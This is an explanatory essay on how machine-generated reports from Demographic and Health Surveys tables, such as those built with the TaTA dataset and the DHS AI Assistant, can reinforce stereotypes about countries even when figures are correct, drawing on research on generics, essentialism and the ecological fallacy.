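# How generated reports on health, reproduction and violence can reinforce stereotypes about countries and regions

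## Reports written from survey tables, and the warning attached to them

In table-to-text generation, a computer program takes a table and writes sentences that describe its contents, for instance that four in ten men own a home. Engineers have built such programs for decades, for uses such as weather reports and sports commentary. Newer ones use language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage.

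Reports generated from health surveys describe whole countries by how many children women have, how many of those children die before the age of five, and what share of wives report violence from a husband. In 2022, researchers at Google who had built a dataset for generating text from such surveys warned in their paper that figures of this kind could amplify stereotypes about the people concerned. People who hold a stereotype attribute a trait to a group's members with too little regard for how those members differ. The researchers' concern would remain even if every number were right, so it is separate from the usual complaint that machine-written text contains errors.

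The model takes only a string of text as input, so someone first has to flatten the table into a single line, a step that researchers call linearisation. The model then writes its sentence piece by piece, and each piece depends on the flattened table and on what the model has already written. The table doesn't determine which cells to mention or which words to join them with, and even four numbers support many true sentences. A model trained on tables and their human descriptions learns the describers' habits on both points. A general chatbot also learns habits from the rest of its training text.

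### The surveys

The tables come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), household surveys on population and health in more than 90 low- and middle-income countries. Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data* describes how the programme began in 1984 to track fertility and later expanded. The American company ICF ran it, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) provided most of the funding. A standard survey covers 5,000 to 30,000 households and is repeated about every five years, according to the DHS Program's *DHS Overview*.

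Women aged 15 to 49 are the main respondents. Every survey has at least a household questionnaire and a woman's questionnaire. According to the DHS Program's *Description of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, these collect data on marriage, fertility, family planning, reproductive health, child health, nutrition, deaths and HIV. Men answer a shorter set of questions. In many countries the survey teams also test respondents for HIV. Some countries add questions on domestic violence, which the DHS Program's *Ethical and Safety Guidelines for Implementing the DHS Domestic Violence Module* require interviewers to ask of only one randomly chosen woman per household. A published figure on violence therefore describes what women of a certain age were willing to tell an interviewer, even when a report states it without qualification as a fact about a country.

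The DHS programme works in poorer countries because many of them have no complete register of births and deaths. Our World in Data reports that the programme was the only source for the United Nations' estimates of maternal mortality in 24 countries. Rich countries count deaths in other ways, so they do not appear in DHS reports. This imbalance has an innocent explanation, but someone who learned about the world only from these reports would read a great deal about dying children and violent husbands in poorer countries, and nothing about either in Denmark or Japan.

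### How TaTA was built

Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022) introduced the dataset TaTA (Table-to-Text in African languages) in *TATA* because almost all earlier datasets for the task were in English. They started from 71 DHS reports in PDF form, published between 1990 and 2021. Paid annotators went through each report, typed every chart into a spreadsheet as a table, and searched the surrounding text for sentences that described or compared the chart's data. These human-written sentences became the references that researchers use to train a model or check its output. Professional translators filled in the missing languages, so each table exists in Arabic, English, French, Hausa, Igbo, Portuguese, Swahili and Yorùbá. Russian, the ninth language, is used only for testing.

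There are about 8,700 examples in total. The same tables recur in eight languages, so there are only around a thousand different tables. An average table has 11 cells.

The annotators had instructions to transcribe every kind of chart except those on HIV. The instructions include no reason for this. The team may have been applying an early form of the caution it later put in writing, or it may have faced a practical obstacle. Whatever the reason, a model that learns from TaTA alone has no training in describing data on HIV, one of the most stigmatised subjects in the surveys.

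Gehrmann and colleagues illustrate the process with a chart on who owns a house or land, which the annotators turned into a table of four numbers:

| Percent of people aged 15–49 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home, alone or with others | 18 | 40 |
| Owning land, alone or with others | 15 | 34 |

Linearisation produces one line of text. The table's title comes first, then the unit of measure, then each cell as a bracketed group made up of column, row and value, for instance "(Women, Own a home alone or jointly, 18)". That line is all a model receives. The target is a sentence like the ones in the original report, the first of which begins "Only 18% of women own a house, either alone or jointly". Two more sentences add that men are more than twice as likely to own a home, and more than twice as likely to own land. The arithmetic holds, since 40 is 2.2 times 18 and 34 is about 2.3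 times 15. (Nothing in the table corresponds to "only", which the report's writer supplied.)

This example doesn't name a country. The report was about a single country, so its writers didn't need to repeat the name in every chart. Other tables do include country names. A table on fertility has a row for Kenya, and the dataset's documentation on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models, shows a cell for Mali. So the link between a number and a people is sometimes in the model's input, and sometimes added later by whoever puts the sentence under a heading that names a country.

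Gehrmann and colleagues judged sentences by whether each was attributable, meaning that everything in it can be found in, or worked out from, the source table, its title and its unit. A single wrong number or label disqualifies a sentence, although light rounding is allowed. The Kenyan fertility table, for example, gives 4.6 children per woman nationally, 2.8 in Nairobi and 5.9 in North Eastern province. By education, the rate ranges from 6.7 among women with none to 3.1 among those with secondary schooling or more. A sentence that ranks the provinces is attributable, but one that connects the differences in fertility with disparities in education and the use of family planning is not, because the table doesn't show what caused the differences. The standard is strict, and the best model in the paper met it less than half the time.

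### What the warning covers

The three-sentence warning comes at the end of the paper's section on limitations. It begins by saying that health reports include "potentially sensitive topics relating to reproduction, violence, sickness, and death". Gehrmann and colleagues do not explain why these topics are sensitive. Presumably it is partly because they concern bodies and families, and partly because people readily draw conclusions about character from them. People are more likely to call a population irresponsible for a high birth rate than for a low rate of land ownership. The surveys exist largely to cover these topics, so leaving out the sensitive tables would leave very little to report.

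The researchers warn that "perceived negative values could be used to amplify stereotypes" about people from the countries or regions in the tables. "Values" here means the numbers in the cells. The word "perceived" matters because whether a number looks bad depends on what it is compared with. In an example from the dataset's documentation, apparently from Jordan, deaths before the age of five fell from 39 per 1,000 births in the 1990 survey to 19 in the 2017–18 survey. The later figure looks good compared with 1990 but bad compared with western Europe, where the rate is several times lower.

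The same sentence leaves out who would amplify the stereotypes. It might be a person quoting a generated line in bad faith, a well-meaning reader who mistakes a national average for a national trait, or a later model that has learned from such sentences and repeats them where nobody asked for statistics. These mechanisms are different, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The researchers also don't name a baseline for judging whether a stereotype has grown stronger.

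The dataset's makers finish with a request that amounts to an intended-use statement, which says what a dataset is for and which uses its makers discourage. The "intended academic use" is to build and test models that "neutrally report the content of these tables", and users should not take the outputs "to make value judgments". The request covers both how a model writes and what people do with the writing. Even a neutral sentence could still be used to argue that some nation is backward. It is also unclear how far the ban on value judgements extends. Read literally, it would cover a health minister who sees a generated sentence on child deaths and calls the figure unacceptable, though it is hard to believe that anyone intended that.

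Gehrmann and colleagues report no experiment to support this warning. They did not show generated sentences to readers and measure what the readers came to believe, and they cite no case of misuse. They did not test for neutrality either. Their annotators answered up to four questions about each sentence, on whether it was understandable, whether it was attributable, whether it involved comparing cells, and how many cells it covered, but none about its tone. The warning is therefore a reasonable worry from people who had worked with the material for a long time, and any evidence for or against it has to come from other work.

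### Who generates such text now

In 2022 this was mostly limited to research. The models in the TaTA paper had to be trained for the task and wrote one sentence at a time. The survey programme has since made the technique available to the public. In July 2026 it launched an assistant that connects chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT to its published statistics, covering 4,655 indicators from 475 surveys, according to the DHS Program's *Meet the DHS AI Assistant* (2026). The assistant uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 to let chatbots retrieve data from outside databases.

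When a user types a question in ordinary language, the chatbot finds the matching indicators, fetches the published values, and writes a summary, often with a chart. The sample answer in the DHS Program's *DHS AI Assistant (MCP)* concerns Malawi, where between 1992 and 2024 the share of married women using modern contraception rose from 7.4% to 66.4% and fertility fell from 6.7 to 3.7 births per woman. The generated text calls this "a clear inverse trend over three decades". That is correct, and probably attributable by TaTA's standard. But many readers will take it to mean that contraception lowered fertility, and TaTA's annotators had to reject that kind of explanation when a sentence stated it outright.

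The programme names journalists and students among its intended users, as well as researchers and anyone who is curious. One of its suggested questions is where stunting (children being too short for their age) is most common, and the natural answer is a ranking of countries by a bad outcome. The launch post's only caution about the text is that the wording will vary between answers. Two people can therefore ask about the same country and read differently worded reports, neither of which an editor has seen.

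Statistical offices may soon have a tool closer to TaTA in design. At a meeting in May 2026, ICF described software that turns standard DHS tables into a draft of the full national report, using a model trained on 40 years of earlier reports. *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), the Population Reference Bureau's account of the meeting, reports that a 16-chapter draft was 86% accurate when compared with Lesotho's actual report, which the developers had kept out of the training material. The account does not define accuracy, so the remaining 14% could be wrong numbers, omissions or merely different choices of emphasis. Trials with countries were about to begin. A model of this kind learns its phrasing from earlier report writers, including their use of "only".

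Other official bodies are doing similar work. The World Bank has published a guide to linking its development data to chatbots, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) for AI-centric Data Dissemination*. In the United States, FedScoop reported in February 2026 that the Census Bureau was exploring MCP, and America's DataHub (2026) described a pilot chatbot for federal statistics with 100% accuracy in returning data. That figure covers only the numbers the chatbot fetched, not the prose around them.

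The evidence on newsrooms is thinner. Gehrmann and colleagues list news articles among the established uses of the technique, but their example is the Washington Post's automated audio updates on the 2020 US election, a very different subject from domestic violence. UN agencies matter here chiefly because they use DHS figures in their own estimates, so a chatbot quoting a UN number may be indirectly repeating a DHS number. Very little stops ordinary users from generating such reports themselves. Anthropic's directory of add-ons for Claude includes *Demographic and Health Surveys*, and according to its listing, every result comes with its survey, country and year. Someone who copies a result into their own text can still leave out the year.

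### Interrupted surveys and ageing figures

The survey year matters more than it used to because the US government withdrew its support for the DHS Program early in 2025. The program dates the withdrawal to February, while Abdel Ghany's *Written evidence* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee puts it in January. The cancelled contract was worth about $237 million and should have run until 2029. Abdel Ghany counts about 60 planned surveys affected, including surveys already in progress for 25 countries. PRB's *2025 DHS Meeting Report* (2025) lists several surveys whose reports and datasets were ready for release.

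In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave the programme a $39 million grant that runs until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The programme announced its "continuation and revitalization" in January 2026, in a post titled *New Year. New Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). By May it had 15 surveys under way and had released six new datasets in six months. It is still smaller than before. Jerving (2026), in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*, reports that ICF has paused regular revision of the core questionnaire and brought back only part of its staff.

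Even when surveys run on schedule, these figures are older than they look. A child mortality rate usually covers the five years before the survey, a survey takes 18 to 20 months, and the next one follows about five years later. By the time a new rate appears, the earliest births counted in the old one happened a decade or more ago. The DHS Program advertises that its assistant stays up to date by reading the database live as new surveys arrive. If no new survey arrives, the assistant still retrieves the old number and may well report it in the present tense, as the writer of the house-ownership sentence did.

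In a country where conditions are improving, an old figure makes the place look worse than it is. Malawi's fertility fell by three births per woman over 32 years. If the fall was steady, a figure ten years out of date would overstate family size by nearly one child. Where conditions are getting worse, an old figure makes a country look better than it is. This could happen with mosquito nets. In its launch post, the DHS Program printed a chatbot's answer that net ownership had levelled off in the mid-2010s and had since declined in a good number of countries. Comparisons are even more likely to mislead, because a ranking can set one country's 2024 survey beside another's from 2015 without the reader noticing. The emergency money completes interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, Abdel Ghany writes. At the May meeting, Mark Mather of PRB warned that if the programme broke up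 into separate national efforts, better-resourced countries would carry on and others would drop out. The oldest data would then tend to be from the poorest countries.

The losses also heavily affect the subjects that the TaTA researchers singled out. Since 2015 the DHS has supplied 70% of the data points for the UN's development indicator on sexual violence, according to the Task Force on Sustainable Demographic and Health Statistics through Surveys' *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025). The task force also surveyed national statistical offices. Of the 45 that reported budget cuts, 34% described moderate or severe damage to their data on violence against women, and 31% to their data on sexual and reproductive health. Only about half of the offices it approached replied, and the task force treats the percentages as indicative.

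A missing figure poses a different problem from an old one. If a country has no recent survey, a chatbot asked about domestic violence there may correctly say that no data exist. But it may instead draw on its training text, and then what it writes about that country's husbands and wives is not based on a survey.

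## When a true figure about a country becomes a stereotype about its people

A figure about a country that is recent, carefully measured and correctly copied can still mislead, because readers may apply it to the people who live there. Suppose a survey in an invented country, X, finds that 30% of women report violence from a husband or partner. Reporting that finding doesn't stereotype anyone, but a reader may conclude from it that "men in X are violent", which is a stereotype, without noticing that they have gone beyond the finding.

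### What counts as a stereotype

A belief about a group is a stereotype when it disregards how the group's members differ. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, a "widely held but fixed and oversimplified image or idea". Here the belief needn't be widely held, so someone who forms it from one generated paragraph has a stereotype even if nobody else shares it.

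The 30% figure is a statistic, a quantity measured for a stated population at a stated time. "Partner violence is common in X" is a generalisation. It omits the number and applies to more people than the women interviewed, but a person can believe it while knowing that most couples in X are not violent, and can give it up if a new survey contradicts it. It becomes a stereotype when that person starts to expect violence from every man from X, or dismisses peaceful men as exceptions.

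Prejudice is an attitude towards a group, usually dislike, fear or contempt. A landlord who turns away tenants from X may have no beliefs about their home lives, while a nurse who believes that men in X are violent may feel only sympathy for the women. An insult is something a person says to demean someone, whether or not they believe it. So a report can contain no hostile words and still leave its readers with a stereotype.

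### Whether a stereotype has to be false

Bordalo and colleagues describe a sociological tradition that treats stereotypes as incorrect and derogatory, and traces them to prejudice or to the interests of powerful groups. On that view, a correct statistic could hardly give rise to a stereotype. The economic tradition instead treats judging a stranger by the group's average as a rational use of limited information.

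The social psychologist Lee Jussim has long argued that his field assumed stereotypes were inaccurate without testing them. Researchers can test a stereotype by asking people what share of a group has some trait and comparing their answers with measured figures. Jussim and colleagues conclude that the answers are often close. Bordalo and colleagues sum up this literature as mixed, quoting the psychologist David Schneider's verdict that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate". Many studies of race and gender report roughly accurate beliefs, while others report exaggeration or underestimation. For age and politics, the evidence points more towards exaggeration.

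The view that stereotypes are often accurate is weak when it comes to nationality. In 2005 Antonio Terracciano and colleagues compared beliefs about the typical member of 49 cultures with personality ratings of actual members, and the two didn't match. This is evidence against beliefs about national temperament, but it doesn't show that people guess badly at rates of disease or violence.

Critics of Jussim also object to what the accuracy tests measure. The psychologists Lin Bian and Andrei Cimpian argued in 2017 that many stereotypes are not estimates of a percentage. A person who thinks "women are bad at maths" has no particular share of women in mind, so comparing the belief with a percentage misses much of it, including any explanation the person has for it. Averaging many people's guesses can also mislead, because the errors partly cancel and the average can be right when most of the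 individual guesses are wrong.

This objection about scoring is the important one for survey reports, because a reader who has just seen the figure of 30% would get full marks on an accuracy test and could still draw wrong conclusions about the men of X. Even researchers sympathetic to Jussim distinguish the size of a difference from its explanation. Cesario (2022), in *What can experimental studies of bias tell us about real-world group disparities?*, cites Jussim's work as part of the evidence that groups differ in behaviour and ability, but makes no claim about whether individual decisions, social structures, government policy or genes produced the differences.

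Cesario adds that social categories have little or no effect on people's judgements of an individual when they have clear information about that person. This is somewhat reassuring about readers who later work with someone from country X, but a report on the whole country gives them no information about individuals.

### How a rare trait comes to stand for a group

Readers may know the right number and still picture the group wrongly. Bordalo and colleagues explain this with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. When people think about a group, the traits that come to mind first are those that set it apart from some other group, and these may be quite uncommon. For a trait t and a group G, the measure is

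R = P(t | G) / P(t | not G)

which is the share of G with the trait divided by the share of the comparison group with it. A trait is representative of G when R is high.

Suppose 10% of people in G have some trait and 5% of people elsewhere do. R is then 2, so the trait is highly representative of G. Yet the two populations are nearly the same in this respect, since 90% of people in G and 95% of people elsewhere lack the trait. Anyone who assumes that a given member of G has it will usually be wrong. *Stereotypes* includes two similar examples. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and about 10% of Irish people have red hair.

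One version of the model calculates the distorted belief by multiplying each true share by R raised to a power θ (theta), then rescaling the shares to add up to 100%. Theta is the strength of the distortion, and at zero people believe the truth. With θ set to 1, the 10% with the trait gets a weight of 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, and the 90% without it gets 0.90 × (0.90/0.95), or about 0.85. After rescaling, the believed share with the trait is 19%, nearly double the true one.

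A change of comparison group changes the belief, although nothing about G has changed:

| Share with the trait in the comparison group | R | Believed share in G (true share 10%, θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55% |
| 5% | 2 | 19% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 12% | 0.83 | 8% |

The figures are invented and nobody has measured θ for health reports, so the pattern matters more than the sizes. Because R is a ratio, a gap of five percentage points produces a much larger R between 5% and 10% than between 50% and 55%. Deaths of young children and HIV infection are rare in rich countries, so a comparison that a reader in Denmark silently makes between X and home falls near the top of the table, while one made by a reader in a country neighbouring X with similar rates falls near the bottom.

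Bordalo and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by showing people a set of everyday objects beside a comparison set. When they changed only the comparison set, people's estimates for the original set shifted towards whatever now made it distinctive. In American survey data, people exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans, especially on issues where one party's position was more distinctive. The researchers apply the same idea to ethnic stereotypes about crime and terrorism, where by far the most common type of person in every group is honest and peaceful, but they don't test beliefs about countries' health. They also accept that repetition alone makes some traits easier to recall, which may matter just as much for a country that foreigners hear about mainly through bad news.

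### Generic statements and dangerous traits

People usually express stereotypes about a country's people without giving a number. A generic is a claim about a kind or group that states no quantity, such as "people in X marry young". Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, point out that no single grammatical form marks a generic. "Birds lay eggs", "a cat is a feline" and "the lion is a majestic beast" are all generic, whereas "birds are singing outside my window" is about particular birds. Generated summaries can contain generics even when the source table gives exact shares.

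Generics are hard to refute because the share of a group that must fit for the claim to be true varies so much. "Ducks lay eggs" and "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" both sound right, although no male duck lays eggs and few mosquitoes carry the virus. But most people reject "books are paperbacks", even though most books are. If someone says that men in X are violent and a listener names ten gentle ones, the speaker can agree about all ten and keep the claim.

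Sarah-Jane Leslie, a philosopher at Princeton, argues that human minds came to generalise what is "striking, horrific, or appalling" from a handful of cases, and that generics (sentences such as "tigers eat people") express those generalisations. Someone who hears that a tiger has eaten a person shouldn't wait for a percentage before avoiding tigers, since a needless detour does little harm and a missed warning can be fatal. Violence and infectious disease fit the description well because both can hurt a person who is slow to generalise, but land ownership doesn't. If Leslie is right, people will accept "men in X are violent" at a much lower percentage than they would need to accept "men in X own land".

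The experiments support this for animals better than for people. In a critical review, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, report that adults in a 2010 study by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman accepted generics at lower rates when the trait was dangerous or distinctive, and that 70 to 77% of participants in another study accepted sentences like "sharks attack bathers". But when Tasimi and colleagues tried human categories in 2017, striking traits made people no readier to accept the generic. Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues told children and adults that "glippets", an invented creature, love to play with toys or with fire. Participants were less willing to expect a new glippet to love fire, and counterexamples swayed them more. (A fondness for fire is a mild danger, chosen to suit children, so this is weaker evidence about wife-beating.)

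Neufeld and colleagues suggest another explanation for the caution that Leslie describes. A swimmer can know that a shark attack is very unlikely and still stay on the beach because an attack would be so bad. Similarly, a person might correctly believe that 5% of adults in X have HIV and still avoid people from X. A more accurate report would not help, because that person already has the right figure, and the people they avoid are no better off than if that person had overestimated it.

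Generics may also inflate a figure as it passes from one person to another. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman told participants what share of "lorches", another invented creature, had purple feathers. On average, the share was about 69% when people accepted the sentence "lorches have purple feathers". People who saw only the sentence guessed that about 96% of lorches had them. With "most lorches" the two averages were 77% and 78%, which suggested that the inflation was specific to generics.

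Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal later found a flaw in the method. It averages all the shares at which people accept a statement, so it would put the threshold for "at least one rhino has four legs" near 50%, even though that statement is true at any share above zero. When they asked participants to set the lowest acceptable share themselves, they found a gap for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" too. Changing "women in X marry young" to "women in X typically marry young" therefore probably helps little. An exact percentage leaves less room for this kind of inflation.

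It is less certain whether readers remember the percentage. Leslie and colleagues think that people fall back on generics, such as "ducks lay eggs", when they process quantities. In their 2011 experiment, 51% of adults accepted "all ducks lay eggs" as true, but the share fell to 19% when a question about male ducks came first. Other researchers attribute much of this to how loosely people use "all" in ordinary speech. These experiments also don't show whether people remember a figure like 30% as a generic.

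### Generic language and belief in an inner nature

A stereotype is harder to change when people think the trait comes from the group's nature. Psychologists call this essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes what they have in common. Children readily think this way about animals, but Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes (2015) argue in *What a Loaded Generalization* that people learn such beliefs about nationality from one another, and that generics are an important way of passing them on.

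In an experiment published in 2012, Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek showed three- and four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. One version used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), another spoke of "this Zarpie", and a third said only "this one". Both children and adults who had heard generics gave more essentialist answers to questions afterwards, such as that a Zarpie child adopted by another family would grow up to behave like its Zarpie mother rather than its adoptive one. In a companion study, the researchers led parents to hold essentialist views of Zarpies, and those parents then used more than twice as many generics when talking to their children about Zarpies.

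Rhodes and colleagues report that such effects last at least several days and first appear at around two and a half to three years of age. They also argue that children respond more to the form of a generic than to its message. Children who heard that Zarpies have striped hair because someone taught them to paint it still essentialised Zarpies more than children who heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie. In the United States, parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of those generics were remarks like "Black people face discrimination". This last finding is a correlation, and the families may also have differed in other ways.

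Other researchers have not found the effect. Hoicka, Saul and colleagues (2021), in *Language Signaling High Proportions and Generics Lead to Generalizing, but not Essentializing*, also used Zarpies, with 100 children aged five and six and 140 adults. Generics, "most" and "many" did not make either group more essentialist. All three led people to expect the trait in other Zarpies, and among adults "most" and "many" did so more strongly than generics. A second study, with 100 children and 112 adults, again found no rise in essentialism from generics.

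Neufeld and colleagues describe a related 2019 finding in adults by Noyes and Keil. Generics strongly affected whether people saw an invented group as a real kind whose members are much alike, but only slightly affected whether they thought something internal made the members that way. Generics reliably led to this second belief, called essentialism, only when the trait was biological, such as growing beards.

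Rhodes and colleagues reply that essentialism has several components and that a null result on one isn't conclusive. They also accept that adults pay more attention than children to the content of a generic. The disagreement is partly about measurement, since researchers differ on whether the belief that all Vawns (another invented people) are basically the same counts as essentialism.

Most readers of health reports are adults, and for adults it is safer to conclude only that a generic statement about a people makes them expect the trait in the next person from that country. It may not convince them that the trait is inborn. But fertility and HIV are biological subjects, so generic statements about them may be closer to the cases where Noyes and Keil did find essentialism.

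### From "30% of women" to "men in X are violent"

Written out, the reasoning that leads from the survey to the stereotype has four steps.

1. In X, 30% of women report violence from a husband or partner.
2. So about 30% of men in X have been violent to a partner.
3. So men in X are violent, and any given man from X probably is.
4. They are violent because of what men in X are like.

The survey supports only the opening statement, and even that statement is unclear about the period it covers. "Report" may refer to the past year or to a woman's whole life, and a lifetime figure includes what a former husband did twenty years ago.

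The share of women who report violence can differ from the share of men who commit it. Suppose there are 100 women and 100 men, and 30 of the women report violence. If 15 men each hit two successive partners, 15% of the men account for every case. If some of the women had two violent husbands, the number of violent men could exceed 30, because the survey counts each woman once. Some of the men may have died or emigrated. Some women will have kept silent, so the true numbers are higher. The share of violent men could therefore be well below or well above 30%, and the women's answers alone are not enough to tell which.

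Even if the share really is 30%, anyone who assumes that a given man in X has been violent to a partner will be wrong seven times in ten. Jussim's side of the accuracy dispute has a fair point here, because the figure does carry some information about individuals. Someone who knew nothing else about a man would be right to put the chance at 30%. The mistake is to turn that chance into a description of him. The generic statement also implies that men in X are worse than men elsewhere, which a table about X alone cannot support. The World Health Organization estimates that about a quarter of women worldwide who have ever had a partner have experienced violence from one, so X would be only slightly above the global figure.

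A related error, the ecological fallacy, is to infer how traits go together in individuals from how they go together across groups. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic demonstration in 1950, using American census data from 1930. States with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, yet foreign-born people were more often illiterate than native-born people. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

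If a country's poorest regions have the most partner violence, it doesn't follow that poor men commit it, since the violent men in those regions might be the richer ones. Drawing that conclusion from regional figures is called the ecological fallacy, though many writers use the term more loosely, for any inference from a group's average to one of its members.

A rate alone also doesn't show what caused it. The police in country X may ignore complaints, a wife who leaves may lose her children or her land, or a war may have ended recently. Men's attitudes may matter too, and in some countries they surely do, but showing that requires other evidence. Explaining a group's worse outcome by its members' character or effort rather than their circumstances is called personal attribution.

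A rate reported on its own gives readers no cues about outside circumstances, and without such cues people tend to explain a group's behaviour by something inside its members. In experiments by Vasilyeva, Gopnik and Lombrozo, which Neufeld and colleagues describe, most participants did this unless the researchers pointed to outside circumstances. When the researchers did so, adults and even five- and six-year-olds readily explained the behaviour by those circumstances.

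Readers may reason the same way about fertility figures. The table described earlier gives Kenya a rate of 4.6 children per woman, which is the number a woman would have if she lived through all her childbearing years at the birth rates of the survey period. The rate varies widely between provinces. It also doesn't show that "Kenyans want big families", because some mothers wanted fewer children and couldn't get contraception. The calculation assigns births only to mothers, so a reader who finds the number irresponsible will tend to blame women.

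If 5% of adults in country X have HIV and 0.25% do in the reader's own country, infection is 20 times as common in X, but 95% of adults there don't have HIV. The rate doesn't show whether people caught the virus from a spouse, from their mothers at birth or in some other way, so it doesn't measure anyone's sexual conduct. It is also a poor measure of how fast the virus is spreading. The rate counts everyone living with HIV, and treatment keeps them alive longer, so a country that treats its patients well can have a rising rate while new infections fall.

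## How a report can be neutral in tone and still slanted

TaTA calls for models that "neutrally report" what a table contains but doesn't define neutrality. The word covers at least four properties, and a report can have one without the others. A neutral tone means no emotional language. Accuracy means every statement matches the data. Selection is balanced when someone who reads only the report forms roughly the picture they would have got from the whole table. A report is free of evaluation when it neither states nor implies that a figure is good, bad, too high or too low.

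The Jordanian figures in TaTA are useful for pulling these apart because they don't all move in one direction.

| Survey | 1990 | 1997 | 2002 | 2007 | 2009 | 2012 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 39 | 34 | 27 | 21 | 28 | 21 | 19 |

"Child mortality rose by a third between the 2007 and 2009 surveys" is calm, accurate and free of evaluation, but a reader who saw nothing else would think that Jordan's long-term trend was upward. "Mercifully, far fewer children now die than in 1990" is emotional and evaluative, but it gives a much better idea of the whole series. "Child mortality fell from 39 to 9" is based on sensible surveys and contains no judgement, but it is wrong. "At 19 deaths per 1,000 births, child mortality is still unacceptable" is plainly a judgement, although the number is right and the tone is even.

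Accuracy is the easiest of the four to check because it requires only the table. Balance depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone studying what went wrong in Jordan's clinics after 2007 would need the same sentence that misleads other readers. The full table also has 28 cells, because it includes three other death rates, so no single sentence about it can be fully balanced.

Models can be very accurate and still be selective about what they include. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. In 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't distort or invent anything. But all four models left out information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most.

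### Evaluation in TaTA's own sentences

The original DHS reports contain evaluative wording, so TaTA's training sentences do too. One sentence about Jordan reports that between 2012 and 2017–18 mortality "decreased only modestly", from 21 to 19. The figures give this wording some support, since the rate fell by about 3.6% a year between the 1990 and 2007 surveys and by about 1.8% a year between 2012 and 2017–18. But 19 is also the lowest figure in the series, so "reached its lowest recorded level" would have been just as accurate. "Only modestly" presents the recent change as disappointing by comparing it with Jordan's own faster decline in the past.

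None of the Jordanian sentences mentions the jump to 28 in 2009. The decision to leave it out may have been sound, because a survey estimate can move by several points through chance alone, but a model trained on these sentences has no access to the reason.

The word "only" in "Only 18% of women own a house" also implies that the writer expected or wanted a higher figure. "Nearly one in five women" or "as many as 18%" would be equally true. The table does give a possible standard, since 40% of men own a home, but nobody wrote "only 40% of men", even though 60% don't own one. The wording isn't necessarily a fault, since a survey programme that exists partly to expose inequality has a reason to point it out. But a model that copies its human examples perfectly can still fail to be neutral, because it copies their evaluations too.

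TaTA's test for attributable sentences wasn't designed to catch this kind of slant. Gehrmann and colleagues report that only 53% of the human reference sentences that annotators checked were both understandable and attributable. Most of the rest failed because they had unclear references or included information that wasn't in the chart. As examples, they cite the two sentences about men being more than twice as likely to own a home or land, not the one with "only".

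The models also imitated the describers' comparisons, sometimes before they could make coherent ones. One of the small models wrote that most women aged 30–49 are "twice as likely to be fed the first birth". The largest model rarely wrote such incoherent sentences, but it sometimes made vague generalisations, such as that early family formation was very similar to "the typical pattern", which left readers to assume what that pattern was.

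### Missing dates, denominators and margins of error

A sentence can also mislead by giving a correct number without its context. The latest world figures on violence against women, published in the World Health Organization's *Violence against women prevalence estimates, 2023* (2025), have a lot of context that a sentence could omit. The report combines several hundred surveys, many of them DHS surveys.

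These estimates are for 2023, but the surveys behind them date from 2000 to 2023, and some countries have had only one in 10 to 20 years. A statement such as "In 2023, 30% of women in X" may therefore rest on much older interviews. Where a country has only one small local survey, WHO's statistical model improves the estimate by drawing on data from similar countries in the same region. This is reasonable, but the resulting figure can partly reflect what women in other countries in the region told interviewers, so it should not be read as a direct measurement of the behaviour of men in X.

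The denominator of a percentage is the group it is calculated from. WHO's main figures on partner violence cover women aged 15 to 49 who have ever had a husband or male partner. Shortening this to "women" changes the claim by adding women who have never had a partner and women over 49. TaTA hints that models may drop denominators more often than people do, though its sample of 50 English examples is too small to settle the matter. In its tables, the denominator is usually in the line for the unit of measure, for example "Percent of women and men age 15–49 who". Gehrmann and colleagues found that 43% of the human sentences in the sample used that line, compared with 25% of the largest model's sentences. The model relied more on the table's title.

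Margins of error are the easiest detail to leave out, because sentences read better without them. WHO estimates that 54.3% of women in South Sudan who have had a partner have experienced physical or sexual violence from one. Its uncertainty interval, the range it considers 95% likely to contain the true value, runs from 32.1% to 77.1%. South Sudan is seventh in WHO's list of the highest national rates, but if its true rate were at the bottom of the interval, it wouldn't be in the top twenty. A generated ranking would normally include the position but not the interval.

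Even in an otherwise careful report, averages hide variation. Kenya's national fertility rate, for instance, matched neither Nairobi's nor North Eastern province's. Regional averages hide even more. WHO puts lifetime partner violence in Oceania at 37.4%, but the rate is 24.5% in Australia and New Zealand and 56.9% in the rest of the region. Within that remainder, it is 57.7% in Melanesia but 29.9% in Polynesia, about the same as in Northern America. WHO also stresses that rates vary substantially between countries in its African Region. The statement "Africa has a high rate of partner violence" may therefore be accurate as an average but a poor guide to any particular African country.

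### Who is compared with whom

Most sentences about a difference treat one side as the normal case. "Women are less likely than men to own land" makes men the standard, while "men are more likely than women to own land" makes women the standard, even though the numbers are the same. Several experiments have tested whether readers notice or care, but nearly all of them were about gender, not countries.

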